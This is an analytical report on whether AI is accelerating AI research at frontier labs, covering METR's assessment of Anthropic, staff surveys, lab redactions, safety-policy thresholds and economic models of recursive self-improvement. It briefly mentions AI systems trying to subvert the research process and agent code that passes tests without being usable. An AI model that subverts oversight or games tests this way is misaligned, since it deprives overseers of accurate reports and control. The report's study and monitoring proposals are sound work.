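The important differences between the figures are in whose time they represent and what counts as success. The rule itself explains little of the gap, because Mythos Preview's measured horizon of four hours is already 15 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes.

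METR measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person new to the code. In its own test, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI's time estimates reflect how quickly its own researchers would work, 16 minutes of their time equals 80 minutes to almost five hours of a newcomer's. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold, and Google's to between about twofold and eightfold. Naam mentions this problem but puts the difference in speed at up to tenfold, which would leave a threefold or fourfold gap.

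The 80% standard is also a problem because it is very sensitive to requests that no agent could complete. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, using METR's formula with a *β* of 1, the 80% horizon would fall to 30 minutes, but the 50% horizon only to 5.6 hours. If 20% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed on all the others to reach 80%.

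Naam's adjustment should correct for this, and he says the uncertainty in it doesn't change his conclusions much. But a difference of a few percentage points can cut a horizon by three-quarters, so the size of the adjustment matters a lot. A lab could measure the problem directly by having experienced people attempt a random sample of the requests that agents failed.

Another part of the gap comes from a weakness in the agents themselves. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on real issues from open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed by hand was good enough to accept without changes. Such code would pass a benchmark with automatic tests but may not be good enough for a researcher who needs to use it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, but newer models could also write code that passes tests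 without being ready to use.

The published success rates also allow a rough check of Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown slowly. The check involves assuming that tasks in OpenAI's two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the ranges, and drawing METR's curve through the two success rates for each month.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
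| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

How fast agents improved in these records therefore depends on the success rate used. Agents got much better at tasks of several hours, but the length of task they can do reliably barely changed because the fitted curve became flatter. The 80% figures are especially rough, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones it was fitted to. Their close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he used more detailed data and adjusted it.

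The flatter curve has two plausible explanations. Agents may still make careless mistakes on small jobs, so people would have to keep checking their work, which would limit how much AI can speed up research. Or a fixed share of requests may be too vague or impossible to complete, which would hold down the 80% horizon however good the agents became. That would mostly be a problem with the measure.

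Naam has good reason to reject METR's time horizons as a guide to what a lab can delegate without supervision, but his case against rapid improvement is weaker. OpenAI's 50% horizon is much shorter than METR's, but by this estimate it has been doubling nearly as often as METR's since 2024. Figures for two months can't show whether that growth is speeding up, and Naam had data from Google for only one period.

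### What researchers think AI is worth

Labs also survey their staff on how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. It told them to count only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra jobs like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

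Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported the October figure of about 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The figure came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. METR gives such polls little weight, partly because people are poor at estimating their own speedup, as its 2025 trial showed. An informal poll may also attract the people most enthusiastic about the tools.

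OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

The answer about headcount implies a much smaller speedup than 12 times. If a team's output is proportional to its size, giving up 40% of its people is worthwhile as long as six people with agents can do at least as much as ten without, which requires each person to be about 1.7 times as productive. If agents made everyone 12 times as productive, the team could lose nearly 92% of its people before its output fell.

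The results may differ because the two surveys took place at different companies, or because people are reluctant to trade away colleagues even in a hypothetical question. Someone may also be 12 times as fast at the work they do with an agent and still depend on colleagues for ideas, criticism and decisions that agents can't provide. A question about trading away colleagues therefore covers more of a researcher's job than a question about speed.

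In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The sample is small, but the result suggests that two years of progress in agents helps OpenAI's researchers more than an extra engineer each would. It doesn't imply a twelvefold gain, since even an engineer as productive as the researcher would at most double the researcher's output.

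### From more work to better models

OpenAI also asked who came up with the central ideas behind its models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named, and the models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another reported having the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas behind both models.

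These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that develops in conversation. But they fit the usage data in OpenAI's September report, in which high-level planning was a minimal part of what agents did, and the tests in which agents handled engineering well but chose research directions badly. One pretraining researcher still thought they were better than AI at choosing ideas, but was not at all confident that this would last.

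If AI were greatly speeding up research as a whole, models should eventually improve faster. OpenAI tracks this with its own version of the ECI, on which its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the public frontier is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, and even that difference may not be real, because its models score higher on its version of the index than on the original.

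Google DeepMind has a similar index, built from 92 tests. iXBT's October article reports that Gemini models gained 0.118 points a month on it after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. This conclusion rests partly on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, who may be no better than other staff at judging how much AI helps.

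These results seem at odds with Anthropic's, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic may be further ahead in automating research, or its gain may have other causes. Timing could also explain the difference. When METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, it pointed out that measures of output lag, because faster research shows up only once it has produced a better model. At OpenAI, agents' total running time overtook human working time only in June 2026, so a growth rate averaged from August 2025 mostly reflects the months before that.

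The indices are therefore good evidence that AI had not doubled the overall pace of progress at OpenAI or Google over the past year. They don't yet show much about the effect of the agents that researchers were using in October, because those agents' contributions will mostly appear in later models.

### Reasons to publicise speed and to hide it

Labs choose which of these figures to publish, and they have reasons to make AI look useful. They sell the same coding agents that their researchers use. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, a post about how customers spend more as they find more value in AI, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of what agents make possible. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, and investors may pay more for a company that seems to be advancing faster than its rivals.

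Labs can also describe their progress differently to different audiences. In October, while promoting a product, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin claimed that the company was getting onto a path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create the next Gemini. The safety report on Argon rated the risk from AI-accelerated research as low for now. Both could be true, since a model can help to build its successor without speeding up the process much.

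In safety reports, by contrast, labs have a reason to understate acceleration. A lab that finds a dramatic acceleration may have to adopt costly safeguards under its own policy and may attract regulation. In September the US congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. Labs also want to keep their methods from competitors. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

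Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. McCandlish's second reason deserves some weight as a case for keeping methods secret, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could make a dangerous race worse. But success rates by task length, or the share of changes that people have to edit, reveal much less about how to build a better model. Between them, OpenAI and Google have published both kinds of figure.

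The labs publish some unflattering results, which makes their data more credible. OpenAI reported a 25% success rate on one important type of work, and Google reported no significant speedup. Still, outsiders can't tell what a lab measured and decided not to release, so a figure that two labs report in the same way is stronger evidence than a long list of figures that one lab chose.

### Measures that labs could report in the same way

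OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose what such reports could contain. They recommend using several measures together, because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

Companies could show how far automation has gone by reporting how researchers divide their time, how many researchers they employ, how they distribute computing power between uses, and what share of research spending goes on capital such as chips instead of people. The capital share should rise if AI were replacing researchers' labour. It would also rise if a lab bought more chips for larger training runs, so it is informative only alongside the other figures.

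Records of how researchers spend their time would help answer several questions that the current records leave open. If agents write most of the code but researchers spend the hours they save on checking it, these records would show that checking had become the bottleneck. They would also be harder to misread than counts of lines of code or agent-workdays, because researchers' hours are limited and more time on one activity means less for others.

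Chan and colleagues also want labs to track whether people can still understand and control the research. Labs could record how often AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, what permissions agents have, how many errors get past human review, and how often an AI system tries to subvert the process. Two trends can be more worrying together than separately, for example if a lab relies on AI for more important decisions while defects in AI-generated research are increasing.

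Another proposal is to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up research that makes models more capable. If capability research speeds up more, safeguards could fall behind even as they improve. OpenAI has begun to publish related data. Its documented human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, partly because existing researchers moved into the field. This figure shows where people are working, but not whether agents help safety researchers as much as they help everyone else.

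Chan and colleagues accept that some of the information is too sensitive to publish, so they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. Outside organisations could use public sources to estimate headcounts and how much computing power labs use, build tools to track researchers' time, and design standard surveys.

Labs would also need to define success rates in the same way. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work using Epoch AI's public classification, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If Anthropic and Google used the same categories, estimated human time in the same way and disclosed how many outcomes were uncertain, readers could compare a 76% success rate at one lab with 46% at another.

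## METR's outside assessment of Anthropic

Most of what the public knows about research inside a frontier lab comes from figures the lab chose to publish. In 2026 Anthropic also let METR examine private records. After examining them, METR estimated on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, although the size of the change is uncertain. Whether AI was the main cause is much harder to judge, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence for this from the public version of the assessment.

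### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

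METR set out to learn whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the pace from rising further. It published only a summary of the data it saw, because Anthropic redacted the detailed description. According to that summary, which thezvi quotes, the data included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become
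- training compute, headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents over time, and counts of code
- staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

METR also held about fifteen interviews with key staff, which covered a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

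Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data for it, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believes the two know more about measuring acceleration than anyone else at the company. Outsiders could hardly have understood the records in eleven weeks without such help, but METR therefore depended on Anthropic both for the data and for part of the work of interpreting it.

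In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, to say whether a finding depended on the redacted material, and to state its main conclusions about risk freely. It gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages to redact.

METR had not expected to find a large acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report's opening, gives METR's reason. Research gets harder as the easier ideas run out, and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that this had happened, though they remained very uncertain and some disagreed. Because the result surprised METR, it is less likely to reflect what the staff hoped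 or feared to find.

### The change of slope in October 2025

The main calculation that Anthropic allowed METR to publish uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers its unreleased models. In outline, the calculation has four steps:

1. Give each Anthropic model a score based on its benchmark results.
2. Plot the scores against time, and find how many points the models gained per year up to October 2025.
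3. Find the yearly gain since then.
4. Divide the later rate by the earlier one.

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

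Even the bottom of that interval would be a substantial acceleration. However, the interval covers only chance variation around the two lines. It doesn't account for an unusually slow baseline, or for a single jump in scores followed by growth at the old pace. If METR chose October 2025 because the scores began to climb then, the interval is also too narrow, since any noisy series has some point after which it happens to rise faster.

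Other ways of analysing the scores give different answers:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR's range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Toby Ord's reading, with a one-off jump | about 1.4 times |

METR changed the statistical method, swapped benchmarks and left out certain models, and Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a ratio of around two. A ratio of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly accelerated. That figure is not typical, but it shows that the result can depend on the method.

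Ord, a philosopher, objects more specifically that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 in the year after. If 5 of those 19 points came from the size of the Mythos run, the other 14 would be only 1.4 times the old rate. Ord's figure therefore implies that the jump equalled about half a year of progress at the earlier pace.

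That is a plausible size for the jump. According to Todd, Mythos appeared to make six months of progress on the AECI in two months, a gain of four months. Removing those four months from the year's progress would lower the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6. Part of METR's estimate may well reflect a step that Anthropic won't repeat, but a step of this size leaves much of the acceleration unexplained.

The models that came after Mythos matter most here, because their scores should return to the old slope if Mythos was a one-time jump. Anthropic gave METR the scores of three such models that it had not released. According to The Indian Express, they were code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. thezvi bases the argument against a one-time jump on these scores.

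With only three models, small decisions about how to plot them can matter. For example, an unreleased model has no release date. If an analyst dated older models by release and the newest ones by the end of training, the newest would appear too early on the chart and the recent slope would look too steep. A two-month shift would turn a gain of 19 points in 14 months into 19 points in 12, which is enough to raise the ratio from a true value of about 1.6 to about 1.9. The comparison is fair only if all the dates mark the same stage of development.

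METR's overall judgement also draws on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range reflects METR's uncertainty better than the narrower confidence interval does. The judgement applies only to "well-specified tasks", whose results a program or a language model can grade.

### Ruling out training compute

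METR found that the faster pace did not come from faster growth in training compute. It is less confident about what did cause the acceleration.

Anthropic may still have been using more compute each year. Suppose a lab triples its training compute every year, and each tripling adds 5 points to its models' scores. Compute then adds 5 points every year, however large the training runs become. If the models' total gain rises from 10 points a year to 19, and everything other than compute still adds 5, compute must add 14. The lab would have to multiply its compute by about 22 each year instead of by 3.

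A change that large would be obvious in a company's records, so METR's confidence is reasonable even though readers can't see the figures. METR's assessment also doesn't conflict with Ord's objection, because one unusually large run can lift one model above the trend without making compute grow faster over the whole period.

The exclusion covers only training compute. Anthropic could also have hired more people, bought better data, run more experiments or made a breakthrough in its methods. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the pace began to rise in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

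That reasoning works well against a one-time cause, such as a breakthrough or a new collection of data, because once it has raised the models' scores, the lab needs another one to keep up the faster pace. The reasoning is weaker against an input that keeps growing faster than it used to. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, by Todd's estimate, so the company could have kept increasing its spending on staff, data and experiments throughout the year. METR had the headcount figures and could check the growth in staff. Readers can't, and they don't know how fast spending on data and experiments rose.

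Spending also makes it harder to separate AI's contribution from other causes. A lab can have AI do more of its research by buying ten times as much running time for the same agents, or by running better agents for the same price. Both would count towards AI's share of the acceleration, but only the second comes from progress in AI, and the first would end when the budget stopped growing.

### The 80% guess

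METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in the pace of AI progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1, and other causes contribute 0.2. Without AI's contribution the pace would be 1.2, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

If the pace has risen by a factor of only 1.3, the same 80% share would mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2. If the pace has tripled, AI's factor would be 2.1. The estimate of AI's effect is therefore uncertain because the size of the acceleration is uncertain, and the 80% figure is also in doubt.

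The evidence that METR could publish includes researchers' own accounts. One researcher told METR that Anthropic finds promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Used this way, AI could speed up research even if its judgement is poor. The approach resembles the experiments in which agents tried many methods and kept the best. METR also found the interviews and staff surveys consistent with a doubling of the pace, but hard to interpret.

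Timing is also part of the case, since the acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large role in those months too, so the starting date isn't enough to separate AI's effect from theirs. According to METR, AI's contribution grew and had become the main cause by October 2026. The best evidence for that would be monthly records showing AI's role growing as the other causes faded. The fast pace continued, which fits METR's account but also fits steadily rising spending.

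Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by helping people, although researchers saw early signs of it working entirely on its own in several parts of the training process. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The estimate therefore implies that many people, each working faster with Claude, together made the whole lab progress much faster than before, not that Claude was designing its successors.

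METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new methods, training compute, experiment compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Rodriguez reports that METR can't rule out much faster progress within six months. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers don't know which ones looked serious for a time or what changed METR's mind.

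### What the redactions hide

Outsiders can examine the AECI trend and try other ways of fitting it. But they can't run the unreleased models to confirm their scores, and they can't follow most of the reasoning behind the 80% guess. METR included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It admits that the public must rely on its judgement, as Rodriguez puts it, "much more" than would be ideal.

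The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that critics of the AECI trend are focusing on the wrong evidence, because the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

That is a reason to give METR's judgement more weight than the AECI alone would justify. But the hidden evidence is probably not decisive. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Even someone who trusts METR completely should still accept its range of 1.3 to 3.

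McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that helping other labs go faster would increase the risks METR worries about. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he calls this a tradeoff that Anthropic is still assessing, and promises a report with the company's own analysis of its pace.

That argument is weaker for a headcount chart or a breakdown of the acceleration by cause than for technical methods. But rivals might learn where to invest even from a breakdown, and METR says some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material Anthropic could have published safely.

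Confidential review is one way around this problem. Thezvi wants members of Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that they subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then check whether the evidence supports the conclusion without revealing that evidence to other labs.

Anthropic has agreed to narrower redactions in a separate arrangement. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. If similar terms applied to a future study of acceleration, METR could probably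 publish much more of its evidence.

### Catching up with rivals

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower ratio it gets when it uses all developers' models. Anthropic may have been behind and then caught up, in which case part of the 1.9 reflects its slow start. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did. In that case, some of the rivals' earlier gains came from tuning, and Anthropic's own history is the fairer baseline.

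Catching up can't easily explain Anthropic's progress in the second half of 2026. A lab that benefits from following others should slow down when it reaches the front. Anthropic set a public record with Claude Fable 5 in June, and Rodriguez reports that the three unreleased models that followed are better than any the public has seen. Anthropic was no longer catching up when it trained those three, unless rivals had stronger unreleased models whose methods it could learn from.

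The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but says the check convinced him. The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 remains, but his check makes it less likely that Anthropic's acceleration is only an effect of starting behind.

### A slow baseline

The ratio also depends on the period before October 2025. If Anthropic's underlying pace in those years was 25% faster than its scores suggest, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The acceleration would disappear entirely only if the underlying pace had been nearly twice what METR measured. METR concedes that early growth may have been unusually low, so some correction may be right, but one that large would need strong evidence.

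The baseline period in METR's overall judgement starts in March 2024, a month before the acceleration that Epoch AI found in the public trend. Nearly all of the baseline therefore falls after progress at the public frontier had sped up, so the doubling isn't just the 2024 acceleration counted again.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

Since late 2025, labs may have improved their models most on the kinds of work that benchmarks cover. The AECI focuses on tasks that are easy to grade, so progress on messier work could have sped up much less. METR gives this as another reason its estimate might be too high.

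METR also notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated how quickly models' practical effects were growing. Rodriguez reports that mathematics scores have not risen much faster, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A benchmark can't measure that kind of advance when models already answer most of its questions correctly.

These two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The index's relevance to research at a lab depends on how much of that work resembles the tasks in the index. An acceleration limited to checkable tasks could still matter a great deal if most of the work of building a model consists of such tasks.

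### Why the public frontier looks steady

A simple example shows how one of the leading labs could double its pace without changing Epoch AI's steady trend for the best public models.

Suppose the public frontier rises 14 points a year, while Anthropic gains 10 points a year until October 2025, when it is 3 points behind, and 19 points a year after that. Anthropic is then improving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, but only about 1.4 times the frontier's. It closes the gap by 5 points a year, so it catches up about seven months later, in May 2026. Until then, other companies set the records, so the public trend doesn't change.

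After that, Anthropic pulls ahead of the old trend by less than half a point a month. By early September the record would be less than two points above the trend, even if Anthropic released every model as soon as it was ready. Epoch AI's 90% range for that month extended 5.5 points above the trend, so a two-point difference would have been impossible to notice.

The figures in this example are invented, and the AECI and the ECI are not the same scale. But the example shows that a ratio of 1.9 is compatible with the steady public record. It also shows that much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline, since Anthropic's pace looks more dramatic compared with its own past than with the rest of the industry.

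Infobae reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the safety document that accompanied the model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, though most of the acceleration was visible without the latest of them.

If this account is right, and Anthropic keeps up its pace and releases its best models, the public record should climb clearly above the 14-point trend during 2027. If the record stays on the trend after those releases, either Anthropic has slowed down again or the AECI overstated its progress.

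### From "very low" risk to a crossed threshold

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an early warning if AI plausibly caused it. Before crossing that threshold, Anthropic planned to monitor everything in its own AI development and make its models much harder to steal. During 2026, it quickly changed what it said about how close it was to the threshold.

In February, Anthropic argued in its first risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

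METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. But with only the report to go on, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

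Anthropic's second risk report came out on 14 August and covered February to July in 186 pages. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), with noticeably less conviction, because the models had saturated its best tests of research tasks. Those tests could no longer show that the models lacked an important ability, so the measured pace of progress became more important.

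On that point, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says this compares the pace of research with what it would be without AI, whereas the threshold compares progress with an earlier period. By METR's later figures, progress was twice as fast as before but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, so "less than 2" could be true on one comparison and false on the other.

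In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not. Anthropic itself gave METR a private version of the report along with the other data. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the private figures.

That is less than 2, but the interval around METR's own estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to establish that a company is just below a threshold of 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are consistent because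 the threshold is an early warning, which should come before the danger.

Anthropic's later estimates did not settle the matter. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. Estimates of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card and 1.9 from METR followed. These numbers don't establish that the pace rose from month to month, because the first is a minimum and each uses a different set of models.

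In November, Anthropic declared in the filing for its sale of shares that it had crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company based this declaration on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Under the policy, expected progress counts as well as observed progress, so Anthropic didn't need to show that its measured pace had passed 2. The declaration therefore doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

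The declaration shows that Anthropic takes the acceleration seriously enough to accept an unwelcome conclusion under its own policy. Rodriguez says the policy calls for security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. The filing said only that Anthropic was evaluating the implications, not what it would do.

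## Economic models of AI speeding up its own development

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that doesn't mean the pace will keep rising. AI could give research a single speedup, or each new model could speed up work on the next by more than the previous one did. Economic models show which conditions lead to each outcome. The most detailed calculation so far, from September 2026, suggests that the feedback from each model to the next was too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, though it was getting stronger. The inputs are very uncertain, and changing one of them within its published range reverses the result.

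### Why large personal gains shrink

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest soon takes up most of the time. If *s* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *k* is how many times faster that part becomes, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

In October polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were working about 12 times as fast. If half of the lab's work sped up that much and the rest did not speed up at all, the lab as a whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

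| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if AI is 12 times as fast | Overall speedup if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.75 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10.8 times | 100 times |

The benefit of making AI faster at tasks it already does shrinks quickly, and extending it to more tasks helps much more. A CSET report quoted by Mint describes a scenario in which productivity gains could grow from tenfold to a hundredfold and then a thousandfold as AI takes over more of the research. By this formula, even infinitely fast AI would have to do 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the work to reach those levels. Each step means automating nine tenths of the remaining work, which is probably the hardest. According to CSET, faster progress in such a scenario would soon overcome those bottlenecks too.

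The formula can also underestimate the gain, because it treats research as a fixed list of tasks. When code takes less time to write, researchers find uses for more of it. Suppose they still spend half their time on coding, and produce 12 times as much code and the same amount of everything else. The extra code is worth less than the first batch, but under the common economic assumption that output is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together, their output still rises 3.5-fold instead of 1.8-fold. Researchers can also rearrange their work around the slow step. If experiments must wait for chips, agents can spend longer checking the code before each run, so fewer runs fail.

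Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, used such models to interpret the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers add each day. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. A simple calculation shows why his estimate is so high. If code and other work had to grow in fixed proportion, eight times as much code would mean eight times as much research. If each could partly replace the other, and coding had a weight of 40%, research output would rise by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3.

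Kwa's weakest assumption is that a line of code written today is as useful and concise as one written before 2025. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### When gains compound

A faster lab makes better models, which can make the lab faster still. But the easiest ideas run out, which makes further progress harder. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

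Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency. If *A* doubles, a lab needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

improvement in *A* per year = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*R* is the total research effort. The exponent *λ* determines how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives its growth rate, *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. If both exponents are 1, a lab must double its effort every time *A* doubles to keep *A* growing at the same rate.

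Research effort combines labour and compute:

*R* = (*L* × *A*^*θ*)^*w* × *E*^(1−*w*)

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *E* is the compute available for experiments, and *w* is the weight of labour. The term *A*^*θ* represents AI's help, which makes each researcher more effective as *A* rises. If the numbers of researchers and chips stay constant, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λwθ* − *β*). It rises over time only if

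*λwθ* > *β*

In words, the extra research that AI makes possible must outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next ideas. The table shows two cases in which *λ* and *β* are 1, labour and compute have equal weight, and the first doubling of *A* takes a year.

| | Gains fade | Gains grow |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of *A* multiplies the effectiveness of labour by | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| Total research effort rises by a factor of | 1.5 | 2.5 |
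| Effort needed to keep the same pace rises by a factor of | 2 | 2 |
| New pace compared with the old | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Months taken by the first four doublings | 12, 16, 21, 28 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |

In the first case, AI more than doubles what researchers can do each time, but progress still slows because the amount of compute stays the same and ideas get harder to find. In the second case, the doublings come so quickly that the equation reaches infinity after five years. Real research would hit some limit before then, but a lab could still go through many doublings quickly.

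Even full automation would not guarantee the second case, because a lab with no human researchers would still slow down if *β* were large enough. The mathematician I. J. Good took the opposite view in 1965, writing that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". A lab whose gains fade in this model can still speed up in practice as long as it adds people and chips fast enough.

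### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a model of this kind to real data. They are nine economists, two of whom work at METR. They ask whether AI has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that progress would keep speeding up even if the labs stopped adding people, chips and other outside inputs. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

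1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year, so they set this number at 1.
2. The increase in research effort that comes from a model one ECI point better.
3. The gain in ECI points from better algorithms. They assume that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute, which has added about 4.5 points.

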